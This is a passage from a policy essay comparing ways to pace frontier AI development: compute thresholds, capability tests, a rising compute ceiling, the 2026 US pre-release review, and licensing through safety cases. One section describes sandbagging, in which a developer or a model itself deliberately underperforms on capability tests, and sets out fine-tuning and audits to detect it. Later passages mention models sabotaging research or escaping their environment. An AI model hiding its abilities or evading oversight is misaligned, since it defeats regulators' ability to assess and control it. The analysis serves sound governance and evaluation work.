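The most basic weakness is still timing. Testers can examine unfinished versions during training, but post-training may add a lot of capability. If the final model is over the cap, the developer has to shelve a model it has already paid for. Deleting the model doesn't fully solve the problem, because nobody can prove to a rival state that no copy remains. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

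### When a low score is an advantage

Companies normally want high scores, and some tune their models to popular benchmarks, so the ECI may overstate what those models can do. Under a cap, a developer close to the limit would instead want its unreleased model to score low on the official test. A model with its own reasons to avoid restrictions might want the same. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on tests sandbagging.

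A developer can crudely lower a model's test score by giving it poor tools or little time to answer. It can also train the model to fail certain kinds of question. A model could lower its own score without being told to, if it detected the test and predicted what a high score would lead to. In each case the tester sees a wrong answer and can't immediately tell whether the model lacks the ability or has it but didn't show it.

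The AI Futures Project proposes fine-tuning the model on the kind of task in the test, because a little training should bring out an ability the model already has, while teaching it a new one should take much longer. Testers would train the model on some of the tasks and measure it on others, so that it couldn't score well by memorising the answers. A sudden large jump in the score would suggest that the first test had underestimated the model's ability.

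Testers would need the model's weights, or at least permission to fine-tune it, and would have to give every company's model the same amount of training. Some of the improvement may be real learning, so they would also need to know how much a model that isn't deliberately underperforming usually gains. The method would work less well if a model could also resist the training. As a second check, the AI Futures Project suggests that automated auditors could review a company's research records for signs that it had trained a model to underperform.

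Private tests make tuning harder in both directions, but a developer that can't see the test can't predict its model's score. The developer may finish a year's work before finding out that it has to wait.

### Compute first, tests second

Since a model's training compute is known early and test scores measure the danger more directly, the obvious design uses both. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends treating a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and *Beyond Training* also keeps it as a pre-screen. A developer would notify the regulator before any run above a fairly low threshold. Testers could then schedule time and equipment, examine the model during and after training, and use the results to decide whether the limit applied.

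With a filter at 10^25 FLOP, for example, a company planning a 5×10^25 FLOP run would have to submit the model for testing. If the cap was a score of 167, the company could use the model at once if it scored 150, far below the best models, but would have to wait if it scored 168. A compute threshold alone would treat both results the same way.

The filter has to fall over time. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a filter at 10^25 must drop to 10^24 after one year to keep catching models with the same abilities. Each reduction also brings in more harmless models. About 20 models already appeared to be above 10^25 at the end of 2024, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. Caputo suggests that regulators could save effort by monitoring similar models as a group.

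Using a compute filter followed by a capability test also gives developers two ways to avoid the limit, because it applies only to models that exceed both thresholds. A distilled model might use too little compute to be tested, and a large model might underperform on the test. Regulators could reduce the first risk if they had the power to test any model that seems unusually capable for its compute. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. But Caputo expected compute to decide most cases in practice, because the Commission can't test every model to find the ones worth designating.

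To reduce the second risk, a regulator could add a higher compute threshold, say 10^27 FLOP, above which the limit applies regardless of the model's test score. Companies would then gain nothing by making a model above that threshold fail the test. The rule would also hold back some large models that turned out to be mediocre, and their developers would reasonably complain.

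## A ceiling on training compute that rises on a schedule

A compute threshold becomes a rate limit if nobody may cross it and it rises at a fixed pace. Developers would know years ahead how large a training run the rule allows, and regulators could apply the limit without testing a model first. A proposal for such a schedule appeared online in spring 2023, within weeks of a better-known letter calling for a six-month pause.

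### Two proposals from 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came out about a week after GPT-4. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't stop. The letter didn't define "more powerful". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using training compute as a proxy, and conceded that the governance work the institute wanted would take longer than six months. No pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected one, and that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

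*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposed that all of humanity keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050 (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten). The model was the 2°C climate target, a number that people can agree on before they agree on policies, so the proposal included no means of enforcement. It set the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP for the start of 2022, and from there

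largest allowed run = 10^(24 + 0.2 × years since the start of 2022) FLOP.

The ceiling rises by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 58%, so it takes five years to rise tenfold. The largest runs were growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year when the proposal appeared. Epoch AI now reports fivefold yearly growth, which is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a tenfold increase every 17 months.

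The schedule was much stricter than the letter, although it sounds gentler than a pause. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.8×10^25 FLOP, which the ceiling wouldn't allow until March 2029, so the proposal amounted to a six-year moratorium on larger models. In 2026 the ceiling would be 6.3×10^24 FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, roughly 80 times as much, and wouldn't be allowed until mid-2035.

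The starting date was deliberate, because a ceiling that started from the largest training run on the day of the agreement would give anyone who wanted a looser limit a reason to stall the talks. A commenter replied that nobody would adopt a ceiling below existing models, because everyone without their own GPT-4 would be agreeing to second-class status until 2029. Both points seem right, and the second has become more important as the gap has grown.

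Neither proposal became law. The compute thresholds that legislators have since adopted mostly trigger reports and risk assessments, and they don't cap the size of training runs. But the idea of a slower pace has come back inside the companies. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards.

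### How much the ceiling slows capability

Developers can still get more out of each FLOP under a ceiling on FLOP. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows about 4.75-fold a year under the ceiling (1.58 × 3). Without the ceiling, it would grow 15-fold.

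The factor of three is again only an illustration. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about three, but it measures the falling price of running models, not the cost of training them. At the low end, Gundlach estimates 1.6 in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, with data and model size held fixed. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of ten.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Yearly growth of effective compute with the ceiling | Without it | Time to a hundredfold gain with the ceiling | Without it |
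|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 2.5× | 8× | 4.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 3× | 4.75× | 15× | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 10× | 16× | 50× | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |

A hundredfold increase in raw compute would take ten years under the ceiling instead of about three. But if efficiency improves threefold a year, the ceiling delays a hundredfold gain in effective compute by only about 15 months, and if efficiency improves tenfold a year, the delay is six months.

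This arithmetic assumes that efficiency improves just as fast under the ceiling, which is probably too pessimistic, because finding better algorithms takes experiments that need computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this effect on METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI model completes half the time. In the paper's model, halving the growth of all research and development compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Adding human researchers as a second input reduces the drop from 50% to about 45%. The model assumes that computing power, not labour, limits the discovery of new algorithms, so it excludes the case where AI researchers speed up progress without more chips.

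A ceiling on single runs also leaves much research compute unrestricted. Final training runs use only about a tenth of research compute, according to an estimate from one lab in one year. If compute for training runs grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year while compute for experiments kept growing by 0.7, the time horizon's growth rate would fall by between a third and a half, based on the equations of Whitfill and colleagues. The size of the reduction depends on how much algorithmic progress comes from researchers' labour. Limiting the growth of experiment compute to 0.2 as well would cut the time horizon's growth rate by roughly two thirds.

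Some discoveries need a large run. In experiments Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older network design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16, so a researcher restricted to small runs would have underrated it. But the biggest run doesn't always produce the best model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the publication Transformer, notes that Grok 4 wasn't much better than smaller models such as GPT-5, perhaps because xAI lacked some of its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

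The 2023 proposal partly addressed this by suggesting that a model's "effective training footprint" be measured. When a major innovation cut the compute needed for a given score by some factor, the footprint of every model using it would rise by the same factor. If this adjustment covered all efficiency gains, and those gains were threefold a year, the ceiling in raw FLOP would fall by almost half each year (1.58 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.53), which would limit growth in effective compute to 58% a year. But someone would have to measure the factor, and published estimates range from 1.6 to 60. Commenters suggested adjusting the ceiling using a basket of benchmarks, much as economists measure inflation, but that brings back the difficulties of a capability trigger.

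### Progress that builds up under a limit

Chips and algorithms keep improving while a limit is in force, but developers can't fully use the improvement. This unused progress is called overhang, and it can cause a jump in AI capabilities when the limit ends.

Suppose a pause freezes the size of the largest training run for two years. AI chips have been gaining about 49% in performance per dollar each year, so after two years the same money buys 2.2 times as much compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, each unit of compute is also nine times as effective. When the pause ends, the old budget buys about 20 times as much effective compute. A company can skip the models it would have built in between and train the 20-times model first, and investors may give it more money to do so because the expected return is higher. This jump is still smaller than the 225-fold increase that two years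 of growth at 15-fold a year would have produced without the pause.

Overhang also makes a limit harder to enforce. On the same assumptions, the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year, so a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $11 million in three years. Far more groups could then afford to break the rule. Carlsmith calculates in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that if the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a group with a tenth of the leader's compute catches up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth does so in about four and a half. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, suggests that compute limits may have to get stricter over time, which is the opposite of a rising schedule.

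A rising ceiling releases some of the pressure. At 58% a year, it rises slightly faster than chip performance per dollar, so the largest legal run would cost about 6% more each year, and developers would use cheaper computing as it arrived. One early commenter wanted a limit that rises a little faster than Moore's law. Developers would also use better algorithms immediately, in runs below the ceiling. The buildup would be mainly money and chips that companies would otherwise have put into bigger runs. If training compute would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, the runs companies wanted after five years would be about 300 times larger than the runs they were allowed.

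The gap may be smaller than that, because compute growth may slow without any rule. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and deploying the product. If growth does slow, the ceiling leaves less overhang but also gains less time.

A long, broad limit on AI computing might also shrink the overhang by reducing demand for chips. Manufacturers improve chips partly by making a lot of them, so several years of weak sales would slow hardware progress. A ceiling on individual training runs is much less likely to have this effect. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than supply. Chips that the ceiling kept out of big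 training runs would be used to serve customers instead. Manufacturers would keep selling and improving chips, and owners could move theirs back to training once the ceiling was lifted.

### Shifting the curve or stretching it

A limit can add time at a stage where it doesn't help. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026), Felipe Calero calls the range of capabilities just before models become dangerous the "critical window". Safety research is most productive in this window because researchers can experiment on models close to the dangerous ones, and those models can do much of the research. A slowdown should therefore maximise the time spent in the window.

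Suppose the window runs from 180 to 194 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is one year of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. A six-month pause that ends well before 180 delays the window by up to six months, but crossing it still takes a year. If the overhang is still driving faster progress when models reach 180, say 20 points a year, crossing takes just over eight months, which is less time in the window than with no pause. A slowdown to 7 points a year that lasts throughout the window makes the crossing take two years.

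Calero objects that the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have gained time in 2023, but none inside the window. The 0.2 schedule does better here because it would run until 2050 and so cover almost any window. Its weakness is that its strictest effect, the freeze on runs larger than GPT-4's, would have come in the first six years, when the models were weakest.

Nobody knows where the window is, which is a problem for the argument. Calero accepts this and treats it as a reason to prefer a limit that an authority can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in, rather than a pause at a guessed moment. More time in the window also gives thieves longer to steal a model's weights and lets dangerous abilities spread to more developers, so a slowdown could leave everyone worse off if nobody does the safety work.

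A pause may still be the better choice if a model just below some level is harmless and one just above it is catastrophic, with no warning signs in between. In that case, a rising ceiling only sets the date on which developers may cross that level. Calero also allows for a pause when the necessary preparations would take longer than any realistic slowdown, or when safety research gets little easier as models approach the danger. One commenter in 2023 preferred a moratorium until researchers could show progress in understanding models, and pointed out that climate targets don't include a fixed temperature rise per decade. This objection applies to any schedule with a fixed exponent, because the ceiling rises whether or not researchers have made progress.

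### Getting around the ceiling

The simplest way to evade the ceiling is to build one model from several runs that are each legal. The footprint rule of 2023 and the ancestry count in *Keep the Future Human* would both add such runs together, but the ancestry count leaves out discarded trial models. A company could therefore train ten models just below the ceiling, keep the best, and report a tenth of the compute it used. Leaving out the discarded runs makes sense when counting the compute that went into one model, but the company still learns from all ten.

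A developer can also obey the ceiling and spend the freed computing power on smaller runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a rare measurement of how quickly this happens. In August 2026, the company found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted work on it to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures cover one week at one company, and the restriction was meant to improve security, not to slow research. Still, OpenAI's researchers put most of the computing to other uses without any wish to defeat the rule. This kind of shift is the main reason Calero wants to cap and tax research compute as a whole, with a ceiling on single runs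 only as a backstop.

Developers can also move work abroad, since a national law, unlike the 2023 target, doesn't apply to every country. *Keep the Future Human* outlines a fixed ceiling of 10^27 FLOP with a wider reach. The US government would order any company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there to halt larger training runs. A foreign developer that meets none of these conditions could still exceed the ceiling.

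To enforce the ceiling domestically, an inspector would need logs of each job, which give the size of a run. The inspector would also need the history of the weights, to see which earlier model a run started from and what the developer merged into it later. Without that history, two runs that each stay under the ceiling would look unrelated even if they contributed to the same model. A third record is the company's total computing, including rented and foreign data centres. The amount left after subtracting what the company uses to serve customers should match its declared research. A company could hide training by reporting it as computing used to serve customers, though this is harder with one huge job than with thousands of small experiments.

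A low ceiling takes away much of that advantage, because a large data centre can reach it quickly. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If all of it worked on one run at 40% of its top speed, it would reach the 2023 schedule's limit for 2026 in about three hours. An inspector would have to distinguish those few hours of illegal training from the site's other work. If the ceiling were reset to the size of Grok 4's run, the same site would need nearly ten days to reach it. That is easier to notice, but still much shorter than the months-long runs that make training compute seem easy to police.

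## The United States' 30-day review before release

A ceiling on training compute applies before a model exists, whereas the US government has intervened when a finished model was about to be released or already had been. The closest it has come to a waiting period is the review of frontier models in Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had strong hacking abilities.

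### What the order provides for

In the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's official text, Trump gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework open to any AI developer. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure before everyone else has the model.

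The 30 days are a maximum, not a required wait, so a three-day review would satisfy the order, and so would no review at all. They also cover only the time before release to trusted partners, and the order doesn't set how long partners must have the model before its public release. A model could spend 30 days with the agencies and another 30 with partners, or it could reach the public within a week.

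The benchmark covers only hacking. The order would therefore not cover a new model that was much better at AI research but no better at breaking into computers, even though that kind of model is the most likely to speed up development of the next one. Because the threshold is classified, developers can't determine on their own which of their models will cross it.

The order doesn't state the purpose of the 30 days, as the law and policy journal Just Security pointed out. Press coverage suggests that officials want time to find and fix vulnerabilities before the public gets the model. Another part of the order creates a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies look for software flaws and distribute patches. The review therefore seems meant to give defenders a head start, so they can use the new model to find and patch holes in their own systems before attackers have a tool that good.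 That purpose doesn't require anyone to judge whether the model is safe.

The order also doesn't let anyone stop a release. It expressly doesn't authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. If officials found on day 29 that a model was dangerous, the developer could still release it on day 31, unless the government used another law to stop it. The order creates no rights that developers could enforce in court, so a company whose review took 50 days couldn't sue under the order alone.

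Trump abandoned a May draft that had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reported a fear that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American AI development and give China the lead.

### The restrictions of June and July 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to take two models off the market. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a June 12 directive barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, according to its *Redeploying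 Fable 5* (2026).

The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the method exposed a few minor, known software flaws, and found that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier model releases. Anthropic also pointed out that the government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. This was in substance a pre-release review, and the government still recalled the model afterwards.

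Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the decision to one new safety filter, which blocked a single technique that Amazon researchers had flagged. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's AI testing body, reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted.

By then the government had also stepped in before a launch for the first time. On June 25, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The next day OpenAI opened a preview to companies whose participation the government had approved, around 20 of them according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,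 wrote that the company had planned an open launch for that day. OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9.

| Model | Restriction began | Restriction ended | Length | Who had access in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 12 | June 30 (access back July 1) | 18 days | No customers |
| Mythos 5 | June 12 | June 30 (access back July 1) | 18 days | From late June, a group of government-approved organisations |
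| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | July 9 | 13 days | At first, around 20 government-approved companies |

GPT-5.6 is a better guide than Fable 5 to how long a review before release might delay a model, because Fable 5 was already on sale. Thirteen days is less than half the order's 30-day maximum. But the agencies hadn't finished the framework in June, so none of these cases shows how long a review under it takes.

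OpenAI complied, but wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including the people who defend computer systems. This is a real drawback when the danger is hacking, because a delay helps defenders only if they are among the partners who get the model early, and a list of 20 companies leaves out nearly all of them.

### A framework that is still secret

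The White House announced on August 3 that it had completed the framework by the deadline, and presented it to selected companies the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4 gives the fullest account of it, from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers models that are closed-source (the developer doesn't publish the weights), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define the last two terms. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Officials from several agencies would review the models, and they asked for versions as close to release as possible.

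Officials have told companies that they may add models with published weights to the review later, as Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026). For now, the review excludes these models, including many of the Chinese models that most worry US officials. An American developer could also avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, but the leading companies are unlikely to do that because they would be giving away the product they sell.

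The White House has not published the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that officials didn't let anyone photograph the document at the August meeting, so companies were working largely from memory a month later. One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounts to the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. That leaves the line between a new model and an update even vaguer than under California's law, which at least requires large developers to publish their own criterion.

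Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, asked for the document under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that on October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite a September agreement with the group.

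The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the framework as seven pages long and dated July 31. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies that identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model. They are dated from June 25, the day of the request to OpenAI, to September 17. So the government was choosing early users well before the framework existed, and was still doing so almost seven weeks after finishing it. The list doesn't show how long any review lasted.

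### The argument over licensing

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article in Lawfare, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which had published the argument in August as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that a licensing authority decides which standards a product must meet, who may have it early, and when the public gets it, and that the administration has done all three for frontier models without a law from Congress. The review is nominally voluntary, but OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after watching the government shut down the best models of a competitor, Anthropic. Conner accepts that no single step creates a licence and that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

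Secrecy makes this worse than ordinary licensing, because if the rules are unpublished, an administration could approve one company's model and hold up a rival's, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the reason was security or favouritism. In Conner's most pointed example, a government gives its own party early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the other party.

Critics on the right have reached much the same conclusion. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, describes the Fable 5 directive as the mandatory preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed, and says it involved even less process than the voluntary version.

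The argument is weakest where it links Anthropic's treatment to OpenAI's consent. Conner infers the threat from the timing, and OpenAI might have agreed anyway. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". This supports the milder claim that companies comply because they need the government's goodwill in general.

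The government's leverage also depends on whether the directive was legal. Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs an export licence for certain activities, and has often done so for chip sales to China, according to Just Security. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the authority plausible and the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog is more doubtful, because the directive named the models themselves and giving customers access to a model may not count as an export. If courts agreed with the essay, a company could refuse a review at much less risk.

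The government rejects the description. When Trump signed the order, the White House said the order let companies voluntarily share models with strong hacking abilities, to secure critical infrastructure and the government's own defences. It denied overseeing all new models, which it said would chill free speech and innovation, as PBS reported. In July, an official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). But OpenAI had waited for the go-ahead before its broad launch earlier that month, which is hard to reconcile with the official's statement.

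The government has a stronger case for acting than for calling the review voluntary. Patches stay in place after a model is released, so even a short head start can do lasting good if defenders use it. Congress had passed no law for this situation, and waiting for one would have meant allowing the release of models with new hacking abilities in the meantime. The government also has a reasonable argument for keeping the benchmark secret, since a company that knew the test could train its model to score just below the threshold.

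The government has a much weaker argument for keeping the procedure secret than for keeping the benchmark secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. That distinction seems right, because a developer doesn't need the test questions to follow the rule, but it does need to know who decides, by when, and what they may do with the model in the meantime. The government replies that disclosure could gravely damage national security, and officials have also argued that the document is still changing.

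### Delaying release without delaying the successor

The review has a more basic problem as a rate limit than its secrecy. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 60 days, and each model after the first spends 30 days in review. The table shows the day each model reaches the public.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Day 0 | Day 60 | Day 120 | Day 180 |
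| Review, while the company builds the next model | Day 0 | Day 90 | Day 150 | Day 210 |
| Review, and the company starts the next model only afterwards | Day 0 | Day 90 | Day 180 | Day 270 |

In the second row, the public gets every model 30 days late, but after the first delay a new one still arrives every 60 days. In the third row, the interval grows to 90 days, so the second model is 30 days late, the third 60 and the fourth 90.

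Executive Order 14409 produces the situation in the table's second row. It doesn't restrict training or internal deployment, so a company can use the model under review to write code and run experiments for its successor. A delayed release might even help with this, because the chips set aside to serve the new model's customers are used less until launch, and some of them could go to research. In August, OpenAI moved computing power between projects within a week when it restricted work on Astra.

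Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets the reported limit on employees' access as a restriction on the company's own staff, which would make the framework stricter than the order. The limit may instead be only a security measure that controls who can reach the copy under review. Even if it does restrict the company's staff, it would do little to delay the next model. Companies submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and by then their researchers may have used it for weeks. During the review, the researchers could use an earlier version, and the company would still be free to train the next model. A rule would have to bar research use from the day training ends to delay the successor much.

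The export-control directive was the measure that most clearly restricted internal use. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models, but it didn't stop American employees from using them for research. Nationality has nothing to do with whether a model helps to build its successor, so the restriction was a side effect of the law Commerce used.

Reviews can also run at the same time. Commerce was still restricting Anthropic's models when OpenAI's limited preview began on June 26, and the two cases overlapped until June 30. The order doesn't make one company wait for another's review to end, or stop a company from submitting a second model while officials are still examining the first. If too many models arrive at once, the agencies have to do shallower reviews, because they can't delay a release beyond the 30-day maximum. A queue would slow the release of new models only if each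 model had to stay in it until its review was finished.

The order may slow a company's followers more than the company itself. Rivals can't easily distil a model before its release, so delaying the release by 30 days also delays copying by roughly 30 days. This widens the leader's advantage if the leader keeps working during the review.

### Evidence that would show a slower succession

Release dates alone don't show whether the review has affected the pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9, and by September 9 it had released Astra, its first model to reach the highest level of hacking risk on the company's own scale. Astra might have come sooner without the review, though a gap of at most two months doesn't look like a slowdown.

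The pattern of gaps between releases is more informative. If the review only delayed each release, a company's gaps would run 90, 60 and 60 days, as in the second row of the table. If it slowed the succession of models, every gap would stay long. Researchers would need several gaps to distinguish the two. Suppose a company's gaps normally have a standard deviation of about 20 days. With four gaps from before the review began and four from after, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 14 days. That is just precise enough to detect a 30-day slowdown, but not a 10-day one. At one model every two months, collecting the later four gaps would take eight months.

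Company records would be better evidence if they showed when each model finished training, when work on the next one started, and how much computing that work used during the review. If a company postponed a large training run until officials finished reviewing the previous model, or redesigned the run because of something the officials found, the review would have delayed the successor directly. Usage logs would show whether researchers stopped using the submitted model or kept using a copy.

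Even then, someone would have to rule out other causes, such as a chip shortage or a company's own decision to hold a model back. The obvious way is to compare the companies in the framework with developers outside it, mainly those that publish their weights. That comparison would be imperfect because many of the outside developers learn from the leaders' released models, so a delay to those releases may slow them too.

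## Approving each generation on evidence that it is safe

A government could also limit the pace by licensing each generation of models, without fixing a number of days. A developer could not take the next step with a new model until an authority had accepted evidence that the step was safe. Aircraft makers and drug companies already work this way. In 2023, OpenAI called for licensing powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS. The strictest American state bills have since failed, while milder ones that mostly require companies to publish safety plans have become law.

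To get a licence, the developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model or activity is acceptably safe. The wait for a licence would depend on how long the developer took to produce a convincing case. A company with a modest model and good records might wait a week, while one that couldn't explain why its model had deceived testers might wait a year.

When the evidence that a model is safe is inconclusive, a developer that needs a licence has to wait. If officials only have a power to block, the developer can go ahead until they can justify stopping it, so an overworked or hesitant regulator doesn't slow the developer down.

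### What a safety case must show at each gate

Before training, there is no model to test, so the developer has to base its safety case on the previous model, small trial runs and its own plans. In it, the developer should forecast what the new model will be able to do, show that thieves couldn't take the weights, and set points at which training stops for tests. The AI Futures Project adds that a company may need a plan for a training run that produces a more capable model than the company expected.

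Anthropic recently chose to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment (how well the model's goals match its developer's intentions), as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Other research continued. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, an estimate that Lifland (2026) considers slightly too low in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Requiring approval before pretraining therefore gains little time if the company can continue its other work.

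Before internal deployment, testers can examine the actual model. The safety case must show that the model won't sabotage research, break out of its environment or shape its successor to share its own goals, or that monitoring would catch such behavior in time. This gate slows the succession of models the most, because it keeps an unapproved model from working on the next one. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger also prefers blocking internal deployment to moving computing power away from research.

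Before a developer releases a model to the public, the safety case must show that the model's safeguards withstand jailbreaks and that criminals would gain little from using it. Like the informal US review, this requirement does little to slow work on the model's successor.

The easiest argument for a developer seeking approval for a model is that the model isn't capable of serious harm. That argument stops working as models improve. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards would stop the model from causing serious harm or that the model wouldn't try to, and both claims are much harder to prove.

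### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives bill from July would license examiners rather than models. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to retain an "independent verification organization". The verifier could see unredacted records and question staff, and would examine the risks of both internal use and release. It would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at least every six months, and within seven days if new information overturned an earlier conclusion.

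A developer that finishes a model every 60 days could build three between regular reports, because no model has to wait for a report. When a report recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe its response and the verifier has seven more to judge it, but training can continue throughout. Developers can be fined up to $1 million a day for skipping or obstructing the process, but not for getting a bad report. Commerce could, however, write rules that make some corrections mandatory.

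The standard also sets no upper limit on risk. Under the bill, risk reduction is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier who expected enormous benefits could approve a model with a considerable chance of disaster. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

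The bill's emergency orders are stricter. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, so a suspension can last 135 days before it has to be renewed. Each renewal can add up to 90 days and requires a new finding. If the developer asks for a hearing on the provisional order, the Secretary has to show adequate evidence for it, whereas under a licence the developer would have to prove its case.

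By default, an order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, so the developer couldn't avoid the order by merging or distilling the model. This is stronger than the current definitions of a new model. But an order can be issued only when catastrophe is imminent, and if Congress passed the bill in this form, states such as California couldn't make outside approval a condition of training or release.

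### Amodei's power to block and the EU's power to restrict

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), as quoted by Lifland, proposes a broader power: the government could block releases, internal training and internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk. It would have to follow a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training or internally deploying a new frontier model. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would also test the models.

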